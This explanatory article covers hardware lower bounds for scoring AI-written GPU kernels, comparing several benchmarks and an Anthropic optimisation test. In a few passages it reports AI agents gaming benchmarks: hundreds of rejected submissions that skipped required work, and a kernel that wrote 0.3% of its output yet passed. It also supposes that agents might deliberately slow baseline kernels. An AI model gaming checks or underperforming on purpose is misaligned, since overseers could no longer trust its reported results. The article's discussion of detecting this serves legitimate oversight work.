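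One KernelBench problem multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and its PyTorch program does the full multiplication. Counting that program's operations for matrices of our size would give a bound of 0.137 ms. But a program could instead scale each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry. It would only have to read one matrix and a few thousand diagonal entries and write the result, so it could finish in 0.017 ms. The 0.137 ms bound therefore applies only to programs that do the full multiplication.

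Measuring a program's own operations and memory traffic has a similar weakness. *CUDABench* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written GPU programs, uses these measurements to calculate each program's intensity, then scores its speed as a percentage of the roofline at that intensity. Suppose a matrix addition needlessly reads both inputs twice. It moves five matrices instead of three and takes at least 0.042 ms. If it runs in that time, it scores 100% because it uses the full bandwidth, although the task needs only 0.025 ms.

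Such a limit can change greatly when a program is revised. In one of CUDABench's examples, revising a kernel on an A40 GPU raised its speed by a factor of 2.6, from 115.4 billion to 295.2 billion operations per second, and its score by a factor of nearly 200, from 0.4% to 78.6%. The score rose much more than the speed because the limit, calculated by dividing each speed by its score, fell from roughly 29,000 billion operations per second to 376 billion.

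The work a program must do can depend on its input values. If a matrix is all zeros, the program can skip the multiplication, and repeated values may allow other shortcuts. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) calculates its bounds only from the dimensions of the data and lists this as a limitation.

If the imagined chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the minimum times for the multiplication fall to 0.069 ms for arithmetic and 0.013 ms for memory. A kernel with undisclosed rounding of its inputs to 8 bits could then take 0.10 ms and appear to beat the 16-bit bound of 0.137 ms. Whether that kernel is a feasible solution depends on how much accuracy the task requires.

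*LLM inference speed of light* gives measured figures for Mistral 7B, a language model that writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. For each token, the program has to read about 7.1 billion parameters from memory but does only two operations with each, so the time spent reading memory sets the bound. At 16 bits per parameter, the program reads 14.2 gigabytes, which takes at least 14.1 ms on an Nvidia RTX 4090. The bounds for 8.5 and 4.5 bits are calculated the same way. The table compares two programs, calm and llama.cpp, with the bound for each precision.

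| Bits per parameter | Bound (ms per token) | calm (ms) | llama.cpp (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| 8.5 | 7.5 | – | 10.3 |
| 8 | 7.0 | 7.8 | – |
| 4.5 | 4.0 | – | 6.7 |

At 4.5 bits per parameter, llama.cpp is faster than any program that reads 8 bits per parameter could be. But it takes about 70% longer than the minimum time its hardware limit allows, compared with 21% longer at 16 bits, so the fastest version also has the most room for improvement.

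The table applies to a single user. A service can read the parameters once to process many users' requests together, so its average time per token can be below 14.1 ms.

A chip's arithmetic rate is proportional to its clock speed. If the imagined chip reaches 1,000 trillion operations per second at 2 gigahertz, it reaches only 750 trillion at 1.5 gigahertz, and the bound for the multiplication rises to 0.183 ms. That bound would be false for a chip running at 2 gigahertz, so Lin and colleagues lock the clock at 1.5 gigahertz while timing programs and use the same speed in the calculation.

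Williams and colleagues used the bandwidth that their best test programs achieved, not the manufacturer's rating. This gives a tighter limit, but another program may exceed it. On their Intel Xeon computer, a standard test reached 5.9 gigabytes per second, while one of their kernels reached 11.1.

A true lower bound on the time a program needs to move its data has to use the highest bandwidth the hardware can reach. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, used typical bandwidth instead. They call one step of training a language model "unbeatable by construction" because moving its 88 gigabytes at about 1.5 terabytes per second should take 59 ms, but they measured 56 ms. A program can also beat a memory bound if its data are still on the chip from an earlier run, so Lin and colleagues clear the cache before each timed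 run.

A run time below the bound always means that an assumption, the measurement or the program is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found a faulty kernel this way when it appeared to run 283 times as fast as its baseline on an operation limited by memory, which they recognised as physically impossible. The kernel had written only 0.3% of its output. It passed KernelBench's correctness test because the right answers were so close to zero that the test accepted zeros in their place.

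### From one kernel to the whole program

Even a perfect kernel may hardly affect the program that uses it. Suppose a kernel takes up 9% of a program's run time. Making it ten times as fast saves 8.1% of the total, and making it infinitely fast saves 9%. In general,

share of total time saved = s × (1 − 1/σ)

where s is the kernel's share of the original run time and σ is its speedup. The whole program can therefore become at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast, or 1.10 times in this example, as long as the rest stays the same. This is *Amdahl's law*, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computers.

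In September 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used it to ask how much AI-written kernels could speed up real AI models. They recorded where seven workloads spent their time on A100 GPUs. They distinguished time spent in heavily tuned library routines, mainly for matrix multiplication and attention, from time spent in operations that an AI-written kernel might plausibly improve. Copying and other overhead account for most of the remaining time. The table shows four of the workloads.

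| Workload | Time in tuned routines | Time in improvable operations | Forecast saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| The same Qwen model, in training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| DLRM, a recommendation system, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% | 8.6% |

The first three models are transformers, the usual design for language models. If the tuned routines and the overhead stay as they are, new kernels can cut the 70-billion-parameter model's run time by at most 8.9%.

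The last column is a forecast, not a bound. It multiplies the improvable share by the fraction of problems on which GPT-5.6 beat the best available baseline and by the time saved at its median speedup. The published figures for all four workloads match its results on twelve recommendation kernels, where it won on 41.7% of problems with a median speedup of 1.552:

8.9% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552) = 1.3%

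For language models, the results on KernelBench's single operations seem more relevant. The same calculation with the study's figures for those operations, 37.0% and 1.235, gives savings of 0.6% and 1.2% for the two transformers in use, which agrees with the study's summary of "roughly 1%". Better kernel-writing systems would raise the forecast without changing the 8.9% limit. The researchers used one type of GPU and one setting per workload, so the shares may differ on other hardware or with a different number of requests processed together.

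The 8.9% limit also assumes the tuned routines stay as they are. Agarwal and colleagues call these routines "already optimal", but they classified them by name and did not compare each one with a hardware bound. Cutting the time of those routines by a tenth would reduce the 70-billion-parameter model's running time by 8.6%, almost as much as eliminating all the improvable operations.

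## Scoring AI-written GPU code against hardware limits

In March 2026 Nvidia released SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark that compares the run times of AI-written GPU kernels with a *speed-of-light (SOL) bound*, the shortest run time possible for the task according to a model of the hardware. Nvidia's engineers already judged their kernels by how close they came to such limits.

Lin and colleagues took the problems from 124 AI models for language, images, sound and video. A language model picked out 7,400 pieces of computation from the models' code, and the researchers narrowed these to 235 problems. Of these, 94 are single operations, 82 are longer blocks, 33 use low-precision numbers, and 26 come from software for running language models. Most problems have about 16 input sizes, and all target Nvidia's B200 GPU.

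### From a program to a bound

Each problem includes a PyTorch program that defines the correct output. A tool called SOLAR derives the bound from this program in three stages:

1. It runs the program and records a graph of its operations, with the size of every array and the path of every result.
2. It rewrites each operation as a formula that lists the dimensions of the inputs and the output.
3. It counts the arithmetic and the bytes from these formulas and applies the roofline model with the chip's peak rates.

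Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, give a small example. A program multiplies an input of 2 × 128 × 256 numbers by a 256 × 512 matrix, then multiplies the result by a 512 × 64 matrix. The number of multiplications is the product of all the dimensions involved:

first step: 2 × 128 × 256 × 512 = 33.6 million

second step: 2 × 128 × 512 × 64 = 8.4 million

With one addition for each multiplication, the total is 83.9 million operations, which take at least 0.82 microseconds on an H100 GPU. The inputs and the final output take up 0.99 megabytes, and moving them takes about 0.5 microseconds, so the bound is the larger time, 0.82 microseconds. This bound assumes that a program merges the two steps. If the steps ran separately, they would move 2.03 megabytes and take at least 1.00 microsecond.

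The second stage needs a conversion rule for every kind of PyTorch operation, so SOLAR keeps a table of tested rules. If the table has no rule for an operation, a language model writes one, and SOLAR compares the rule's output with PyTorch's. The model tries again if the outputs differ, and SOLAR adds the rule to the table only after it passes.

In June 2026 Huang and colleagues described a newer version of SOLAR in which the language model translates the whole program into simple loops. SOLAR runs the translation, compares its output with the original's, and then calculates the bound without using the model again. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the bound directly. It was right on 83% of 270 KernelBench problems, including all 100 chains of operations but only 19 of the 50 problems at the next level. Of its 46 wrong answers, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

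Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong translation can pass the output comparison if the sampled inputs don't expose the error. An overseer who relies on a SOLAR bound therefore has good evidence, but not proof, that the bound is correct.

### The SOL score

Lin and colleagues combine three run times into one score:

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

T_k is the run time of the kernel under test, T_SOL is the bound, and T_b is the run time of a baseline. The inner fraction is the share of the distance from the baseline to the bound that still remains. Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100:

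| Run time | Share of the distance remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150/50 = 3 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 50/50 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 25/50 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 55 | 5/50 = 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 |

A kernel scores 0 if it gives wrong answers, 0.5 if it matches the baseline, and 1 if it reaches the bound. The benchmark score is the mean over all problems.

Lin and colleagues ran the benchmark on a system of AI agents that worked in rounds, where each new group could build on earlier correct kernels. The kernels' speedups over PyTorch were almost uncorrelated with the ratios of their run times to the bound (r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales). A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the bound.

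The median score was 0.732. The baseline in this experiment was the PyTorch program, so at that score about 37% (1/0.732 − 1) of the gap between PyTorch's run time and the bound remained. A kernel can score high and still be far from the bound. If PyTorch takes 100 microseconds, the kernel 10 and the bound is 1, the score is 0.92, even though the kernel's run time is ten times the bound. When Huang and colleagues later applied SOLAR to the benchmark's 3,957 combinations of problem and input size, the best run times achieved had a geometric mean of 10 to 36 times the bound, depending on the category.

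Lin and colleagues support the score by reporting that it has a 0.98 correlation with the share of the distance to the hardware bound that a kernel has closed. But with PyTorch as the baseline, the score equals 1/(2 − share closed), so the two would correlate closely even if the bounds were wrong.

Lin and colleagues also rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, because the agents had gamed the test instead of writing a faster kernel that did the required work. Automatic checks and a language model that read the code caught them. A person also reviews any kernel before it becomes a baseline.

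### What happens when the baseline moves

After the experiment, Lin and colleagues adopted the agents' best kernels as the baselines for future submissions. A kernel that had scored 0.732 against PyTorch scores 0.5 when it becomes the baseline, although its speed and the bound have not changed. In the example with a 1-microsecond bound and a 10-microsecond kernel, replacing the 100-microsecond baseline with a 12-microsecond one lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.55.

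Lin and colleagues had not published the baselines when they released the benchmark, and they plan to replace them again as better kernels appear. Scores from different releases are therefore hard to compare. The ratio of run time to bound avoids this problem because it doesn't use the baselines. If the agents that wrote the baselines had deliberately made them slow, every later score would be higher, but the ratio would not change.

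The newer baselines can still be far from the best possible performance. *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to write kernels for several of the benchmark's problems. The table gives the kernels' speedups on the public leaderboard as of 20 August 2026, when all four ranked first.

| Problem | Speedup over PyTorch | Speedup over Nvidia's baseline | Lowest possible SOL score |
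|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output with addition | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer, training | 291 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| Attention with 4-bit numbers | 1,327 | 43.8 | 0.98 |
| Attention with paged memory | 61,973 | 143.8 | 0.99 |

The last column follows from the formula. A kernel u times as fast as the baseline gets its lowest score, u/(u + 1), when the bound is zero. The kernel in the last row therefore scores at least 0.99 however far it is from the hardware limit.

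The first two kernels have similar scores, 0.546 and 0.535, but we estimate that the first takes roughly 1.4 times as long as its bound and the second about six to nine times as long. We get these estimates by solving the score formula for T_SOL, treating the 16 input sizes of each problem as one. An overseer who wants to know how much faster a kernel could become should therefore ask for the run time and the bound as well as the score.

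### When a kernel seems to beat the bound

If the bound is 50, the baseline is 100 and the reported run time is 40, the formula gives 1.25, which is above the perfect score of 1. Lin and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to audit both the code and the bound.

If a kernel appears to run faster than its hardware bound allows, the kernel, its timing or the bound must be wrong. If reviewers checked only the code, a false bound could stay in use and make other kernels look closer to the optimum than they are.

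SOLAR counts the arithmetic in the PyTorch program, but another program may compute the same result with less. Huang and colleagues found an example in a DeepSeek language model, which multiplies a chain of four arrays. The result is the same whichever neighbours the program multiplies first, but the best of the five possible orders takes only about half as many operations as multiplying from left to right. A kernel that used the best order could legitimately beat a bound calculated from the left-to-right version.

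An overseer should also investigate any baseline that is at or below its bound, because the formula's denominator is then zero or negative and the score is meaningless. If a baseline comes very close to its bound, Lin and colleagues consider the problem solved and stop evaluating new submissions for it.

### Using the bound to decide when to stop

A bound can also save money during the search. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, point out that AI agents can't easily tell when further work will bring little improvement. An agent can measure how its current kernel uses the chip, but these measurements don't show whether a different design would be much faster.

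The Nvidia researchers developed μCUTLASS, a compact language in which an agent can describe many kernels in 10 to 20 lines each. They tested it with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on 59 KernelBench problems, allowing 40 attempts per problem. They then used the run records to calculate what two stopping rules would have saved.

The first rule ends work on a problem when the best kernel so far is close enough to the bound:

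t_best ≤ (1 + ε) × t_SOL

With a bound of 50 microseconds and an ε of 25%, the first rule stops the search once the kernel runs in 62.5 microseconds or less. If the bound is correct, further work could make the kernel at most 1.25 times as fast. The second rule stops the search when the best kernel hasn't improved for a set number of attempts in a row. Both rules apply only once the kernel is faster than PyTorch.

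The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 with μCUTLASS and guidance from the bounds. The last column compares the average speedup with that of the full 40 attempts.

| ε | Attempts without progress | Tokens saved | Speedup kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | no limit | 15% | 99.6% |
| 100% | no limit | 20% | 97% |
| 300% | no limit | 42% | 90% |
| 25% | 16 | 33% | 96% |
| 100% | 16 | 36% | 94% |
| 100% | 4 | 61% | 85% |

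Hari and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and agent design. With the best settings for each, the rules saved 19% to 43% of the tokens while keeping at least 95% of the average speedup. The researchers chose these settings after seeing the results, so a company choosing them in advance might save less.

The two rules justify different conclusions about the final kernel. If the first rule ends the search, the kernel takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the optimum. This guarantee can be weak because some of the best settings had an ε of 300%, which allows a kernel to take four times as long as the bound. The no-progress rule gives no guarantee, since it only detects a plateau. On the first problem in the KernelArc table, a single agent got stuck at a score of 0.441, while a team of agents using the same model reached 0.546. Kundu and colleagues warn that a lone agent can mistake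 the limit of its search for the limit of the hardware.

At the end of the study, the fastest acceptable kernels from all the runs had an average speedup of 3.91 over PyTorch, and the bounds allowed an average of 7.46. On average, the kernels could therefore become at most 1.91 times as fast (7.46/3.91).

### A check that seldom fires

Hari and colleagues also flagged any kernel whose run time was more than 10% below the bound. With a bound of 50 microseconds, this means anything under 45. The margin allows for small measurement errors.

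The researchers had to decide which precision to assume for this check. The KernelBench problems store their data as 32-bit numbers, but the agents were allowed to calculate with 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster. A bound based on 32-bit arithmetic would have flagged legitimate kernels, so the researchers used one based on 16-bit arithmetic.

Hari and colleagues excluded one problem from their study that shows why an audit sometimes has to examine the task itself. Its PyTorch program multiplies two matrices, but later steps always turn the result into zeros, as in the problems that Zhang and colleagues dropped from KernelBench. A program that only writes zeros can finish in far less time than a bound that includes the multiplication. This program is a feasible solution, and the bound is false, if the task is to produce the correct output, but if the task is to carry out the multiplication,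 the program isn't feasible and the bound may be true. Hari and colleagues concede that the shortcut is arguably valid, though it isn't what the problem was meant to test.

The check rarely flagged a kernel, because most kernels that gamed the test were still slower than the bound. For example, if the bound is 50 microseconds, a kernel that skips half the work and takes 60 microseconds to do the rest will pass. A time below the bound is therefore strong evidence of an error, but passing the check is little evidence that a kernel did all the work.

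A language model that reviewed the code caught many more cases. It received the list of operations behind the bound, so it could look for missing work. Without this review, one GPT-5.2 agent's average speedup would have appeared to be 5.34 instead of 2.85.

### Three scores for the same kernel

Two other benchmarks use hardware limits. CUDABench, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has 500 tasks in six fields, including image processing and finance. It describes each task in words at three levels of detail. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Atrex-Bench, which has 30 operations and 440 input sizes taken from Alibaba's AI services.

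CUDABench calculates the limit from the submitted kernel's own arithmetic and memory traffic. Atrex-Bench calculates it from the reference program, so the limit is the same for every submission. Its score is that limit divided by the kernel's run time. The table compares the scores for the previous section's wasteful matrix addition, which takes 0.042 milliseconds when the task needs only 0.025.

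| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CUDABench | 0.042 / 0.042 | 100% |
| Atrex-Bench | 0.025 / 0.042 | 60% |
| SOL score, baseline of 0.200 ms | 1 / (1 + 0.017/0.175) | 0.91 |
| SOL score, baseline of 0.042 ms | 1 / (1 + 0.017/0.017) | 0.50 |

Only the Atrex-Bench score tells an overseer directly how much faster the kernel could become: at most 1/0.60, or 1.67 times.

In CUDABench's tests of models from 2025, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 40.9%, when given the most detailed descriptions and one attempt per task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the best models leave about 60% of the GPU's capacity unused. But the score counts an incorrect kernel as zero, and only 79.8% of GPT-5.2's kernels were correct, so the correct ones reached about 51% of their limits on average (40.9 / 79.8). When the model received only the name of each task, the score fell to 29.8%, but the correct kernels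 still reached about 49%. Nearly all of the drop came from additional incorrect kernels.

Atrex-Bench weights each operation by its share of GPU time in Alibaba's services. One attention operation accounts for 36.1% of the weight, so a model can't get a high score by doing well only on rarely used operations. Of six models, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 10.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 5.9%. The prompts asked for kernels in FlyDSL, a programming language that barely appeared in the models' training data, so their scores might be higher in a more familiar language.

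A SOL score of 0.732, a CUDABench score of 40.9% and an Atrex-Bench score of 10.7% don't contradict one another, because they measure different things and come from tests of different models on different problems and chips.

### Limits that no program can reach

Low scores may also result from loose limits. On the median operation it solved, Claude Opus 4.7 reached only about 10% of the limit in Atrex-Bench, but its kernel was 99% as fast as the one Alibaba uses. Either Alibaba's kernels are also far from the optimum, or no program can reach the limits, or both.

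The chip's limited storage explains some of the gap between run times and the simple bound, which counts each input and output once. Huang and colleagues calculated bounds for KernelBench with and without the storage limit. For single operations, PyTorch's run time averaged 4.3 times the simple bound but only 1.9 times the bound that allows for limited storage. For chains of operations, the ratio fell from 21.6 to 10.5. The formula that Lin and colleagues give for SOL-ExecBench also counts each input and output once, although SOLAR can calculate bounds that allow for limited storage too. Lin and colleagues also note that limits on power or heat may keep a chip below its peak rates.

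Hari and colleagues call a bound "too tight" when real programs can't reach it because of limited storage, and "too loose" when a program with lower precision could beat it. In optimisation, the first bound would usually be called loose and the second false.

The roofline model also underestimates the minimum time for very small tasks, because it leaves out the time the chip needs to start a program and distribute the work. Yang and colleagues built an agent that revises kernels repeatedly and consults a library of optimisation advice. For one small attention task, it produced a kernel that took about 18 microseconds, slightly less than Alibaba's hand-written version. Its score was 0.0035, which corresponds to a bound of about 0.06 microseconds. Most of the kernel's time probably goes on overhead that the bound ignores, so the score doesn't mean that the kernel could realistically be made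 almost 300 times as fast.

When a kernel falls short of the hardware limit, a faster rival shows that at least part of the gap can be closed. On a large attention task, Alibaba's production kernel reached about 36% of the limit, so a better kernel could cut its run time by at most about 64%. The agent then found a kernel that was 1.17 times as fast, so at least 14% of the run time was avoidable.

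## When a supposed limit applies to only one method

AI agents also calculate limits for themselves, and they may stop when they think they have reached one. If the calculation covers only one way of doing the task, a program that does it another way may still be much faster. This happened with a test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used for hiring engineers.

### The test and the mistaken limit

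Tristan Hume of Anthropic designed a hiring test in which candidates rewrite a program for a simulated chip so that it finishes in as few clock cycles as possible. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024. Hume recounts in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 took the test under the candidates' two-hour limit. It reached the passing score in less than an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory bandwidth made further progress impossible. Most people come to the same conclusion. When Hume told Claude how few cycles were achievable, it thought for a while and found a way around the supposed limit. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best human score in that time.

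Anthropic later published a version of the test, which *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) explains in detail. The data include a tree of 2,047 random numbers in 11 levels, with one number at the top, two below it, and so on down to 1,024. The program starts with 256 input values, all at the top of the tree. In each of 16 rounds, it does three things for every input:

1. It combines the input's value with the tree number at the input's current position, using XOR, an operation that works bit by bit.
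2. It scrambles the result with a fixed formula called a hash.
3. It moves the input down to the left if the new value is even and to the right if it is odd.

After round 11, the inputs have reached the bottom and all return to the top, so the last five rounds go through the top five levels again.

In one cycle, the chip can do 12 operations on single numbers, 6 operations on groups of eight numbers, 2 loads from main memory, 2 stores, and 1 selection, which is explained below. One load can fetch eight numbers if they are next to each other in memory. But the inputs soon spread out across the tree, so each seems to need its own load in every round:

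256 × 16 = 4,096 loads

4,096 / 2 = 2,048 cycles

Hume doesn't give Claude's calculation, but this is the obvious one, and *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* derives the same apparent minimum. Several AI efforts levelled off just above it. Claude Opus 4, an older model, took many hours to reach 2,164 cycles. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, a search with Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour and barely improved in the next two hours. One possible reason is that these programs were still doing every load.

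### How selections replace loads

In the first round, all 256 inputs are at the top of the tree, so the program can load one number and use it for all of them. In the second round, each input needs one of two numbers. The program can load both in advance and use a selection instruction to pick one for each of eight inputs, based on the direction each input took. With four possible numbers, the program selects one from the left pair and one from the right pair, then selects between those two. In general, a level with m numbers takes m − 1 selections for each group of eight inputs.

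The number of selections nearly doubles with each level, so replacing every load this way would take far too long. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* uses selections for the top four levels, which account for 8 of the 16 rounds because the inputs pass through them twice. The 256 inputs form 32 groups of eight:

selections: 2 × 32 × (0 + 1 + 3 + 7) = 704, or 704 cycles

remaining loads: 8 × 256 = 2,048, or 1,024 cycles

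The chip can select and load at the same time, so the limit from memory falls from 2,048 to a little over 1,024 cycles. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* also uses the arithmetic circuits for some of the selecting. It replaces more than 280 of the 512 groups of eight loads, leaving fewer than 232 groups, which take fewer than 928 cycles to load.

### A second limit, and how it fell

Once the program does fewer loads, arithmetic becomes the main constraint. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* counts 16 operations per input in each round: 1 to combine the value with the tree number, 12 for the hash, and 3 to find the next position. The chip can do 12 + 6 × 8 = 60 operations per cycle.

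256 × 16 × 16 = 65,536 operations

65,536 / 60 ≈ 1,092 cycles

The post calls this a lower bound "assuming we compute exactly as described", and its own program takes 1,218 cycles. But a program can compute the same results with fewer operations. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* merges two neighbouring steps of the hash, reducing them from four operations to three. It also avoids an XOR with a fixed constant at the end of the hash. The next round begins with another XOR, and the order of XORs doesn't matter, so the program can build the constant into the preloaded tree numbers beforehand. This works in the seven rounds followed by a round in the top four levels.

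The original count also includes unnecessary work. The program doesn't need to calculate the next position after round 11, because every input returns to the top, or after round 16, because the task is over. The table shows how the limit falls as we apply these savings one after another.

| Operations counted | Total | Cycles at 60 per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Original count | 65,536 | 1,092 |
| Two hash steps merged | 61,440 | 1,024 |
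| Constant built into preloaded numbers | 59,648 | 994 |
| Unneeded positions left out | 58,112 | 969 |

Even 969 cycles isn't a bound on the optimum, because someone may find another way to save cycles. The table also doesn't show that 969 is achievable, since it leaves out the extra work of selecting.

AI systems have beaten both original limits. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its count to 1,363 cycles after many hours in an improved setup. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, reached 1,138 with a system in which one AI agent repeatedly revises how the search works. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, reached 1,103 with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that shared notes and programs. Claude Fable 5 then reached 999 in four hours, according to Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*.

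| Program | Cycles | Compared with 2,048 | Compared with 1,092 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,164 | 6% above | 98% above |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 | 13% below | 64% above |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved setup | 1,363 | 33% below | 25% above |
| Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 1,103 | 46% below | 1% above |
| Claude Fable 5 | 999 | 51% below | 9% below |

The result of 999 cycles proves that at least 104 of the 1,103-cycle program's cycles, or 9%, were avoidable. An overseer who trusted the limit of 1,092 would have thought the program was within about 1% of the optimum. All four agents reached 1,103 and none went lower, which would have seemed to confirm this. But their results were not independent, since 36% of their attempts built directly on another agent's program.

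Paradigm warns that 999 comes from a single run that others may not be able to repeat. Fable 5 may also have learned some of the tricks from solutions people had published. Neither point matters for the limit of 1,092, because one valid program is enough to refute it. The score of 999 is not necessarily the record. Paradigm lists it only for comparison with the entries in its public contest, which has had 667 players and 14,165 runs.

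### Strassen and FlashAttention

A limit on one algorithm applies only to programs that use it, unlike a bound on the problem itself, which applies to every correct program. The difference can be large, as two well-known algorithms show.

The first is a way to multiply matrices with less arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes 137 billion operations, or at least 0.137 milliseconds on the imagined chip from the section on hardware limits. Suppose we divide each matrix into four blocks, a, b, c and d in the first and e, f, g and h in the second. The ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough. For example, the top-right block of the result is af + bh, which Strassen's method calculates as

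a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh

This still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products to compute other blocks of the result. The seven multiplications and the 18 additions and subtractions of blocks take about 120 billion operations, so the minimum time for arithmetic falls to 0.120 ms. Using the same method inside each block would lower that time further.

Strassen's method isn't always faster in practice. If the program did the 18 additions and subtractions as separate steps, they would move 453 million bytes and take 0.113 ms, far more than the 0.017 ms saved on multiplication. The ordinary method may therefore be a good choice, but 0.137 ms is a bound only on that method.

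FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces memory traffic instead. In attention, a language model compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of 67 million scores. The program turns each row into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average lists of numbers, one list per token.

A straightforward program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back for the averaging. At 2 bytes per number, this moves 537 million bytes and takes at least 0.134 ms on the imagined chip. If each list has 128 numbers, the main arithmetic takes only 0.034 ms, so memory traffic appears to be the limit.

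FlashAttention calculates the scores in small blocks and never writes the table to main memory. Each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of the exponentials in its row, and that sum isn't available until the program has gone through the whole row. The program therefore keeps two running totals, one of the exponentials and one of the lists multiplied by their exponentials, and divides the second by the first at the end. It also rescales the totals as it goes so that the numbers don't become too large. The result is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding.

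The inputs and output total only 8.4 million bytes. FlashAttention must read some inputs several times, but with large enough blocks these reads take less time than the arithmetic. The limit then falls from 0.134 to 0.034 ms. A roofline calculation that counted only inputs and outputs would have avoided the false limit, because it wouldn't have assumed that every program must store the table.

Hume found a similar case while designing a replacement test. The task was to find a fast way to transpose data (swap its rows and columns). Claude Opus 4.5 instead transposed the whole computation, so the data could stay as they were. A limit on how fast the chip can transpose data would not have applied to this program.

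### What a bound on every program requires

To prove a bound on the problem, we need a reason why no correct program can do better, including programs nobody has thought of. The easiest reasons concern data. In Anthropic's test, every result depends on its input, so a correct program has to load all 256 inputs. It can load at most 16 numbers per cycle, so loading them takes at least 16 cycles. This bound is valid but too weak to show whether 999 cycles is close to the optimum.

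Bounds of this kind are much stronger when a program has to fetch a lot of data and can use each number only once. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, had AI agents write three kernels that help a language model generate text on a chip made by FuriosaAI. Each final kernel takes at most 1.25 times the cycles needed just to move its weights (the model's stored parameters). If the chip must fetch every weight from memory each time, no algorithm can make the kernels more than 1.25 times as fast. As with Mistral 7B, storing the weights with fewer bits would lower the minimum number of cycles.

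Limits on arithmetic are harder to prove because a program can calculate combinations that seem unrelated to the result and cancel them out later, as Strassen's method for multiplying matrices does. A proof has to rule out every such combination. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications, but his proof doesn't establish the minimum for larger matrices. Applying Strassen's method twice to 4 × 4 matrices takes 49 multiplications, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers.

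A computer can prove that a very short program is the shortest possible by ruling out every shorter one. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 machine instructions, one fewer than the best version known before. Later exhaustive searches showed that no shorter program can do this with the same kinds of instructions.

Three of the 17 instructions load the numbers and three store them, which leaves 11 for the sorting. If a program has four storage places, called registers, and four kinds of instruction that each use two different registers, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 possible instructions at each step and about 6 × 10^16 sequences of ten. A search can avoid most of these by tracking what each partial program does to the six possible orders of 1, 2 and 3. If two partial programs have the same effect on all six, the search needs to continue only one. It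 can also discard any program that has overwritten the last copy of a number. A program that sorts all inputs must sort these six, so if no shorter program sorts them, 17 is the minimum.

Even this proof depends on the instructions allowed. If a chip can find the smaller or larger of two numbers in one instruction, a program can put a pair in order by copying one number, taking the minimum, and taking the maximum. Sorting three numbers this way means ordering three pairs, which takes nine instructions. Loading and storing the numbers takes six more, so the program needs only 15.

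Exhaustive search becomes impractical because each extra instruction can multiply the number of programs by 48. For longer programs, engineers can fix a list of operations and use branch and bound to look for the shortest schedule. If the search finishes, it would prove that no schedule of those operations is shorter, but a program with different operations could still be faster.

### Questions to ask about a claimed limit

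An overseer can often find out whether a limit applies to only one method, even without knowing a better method. The table applies four questions to the limit of 2,048 cycles.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the calculation count, and must every correct program do it? | It counts a separate load for each input in each round, which a program can partly avoid. |
| Does it count the same data more than once? | Yes. The 4,096 loads fetch at most 2,047 different numbers, and the top one 512 times. |
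| Could an idle part of the chip take over some of the work? | Yes. The program can replace loads with selections and arithmetic. |
| Has any valid program beaten the limit? | Yes, many have. |

The overseer can also ask the AI system to complete the sentence "Every correct program must…" and have a second system look for a counterexample. "Every correct program must load 4,096 numbers" is easy to refute by looking at the first round.

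### Giving an AI system a target

Hume gave Claude a hint that showed the supposed limit was false but included nothing about how to write a faster program. An overseer who has a hidden human solution can give the same kind of hint by revealing the solution's score but not its method.

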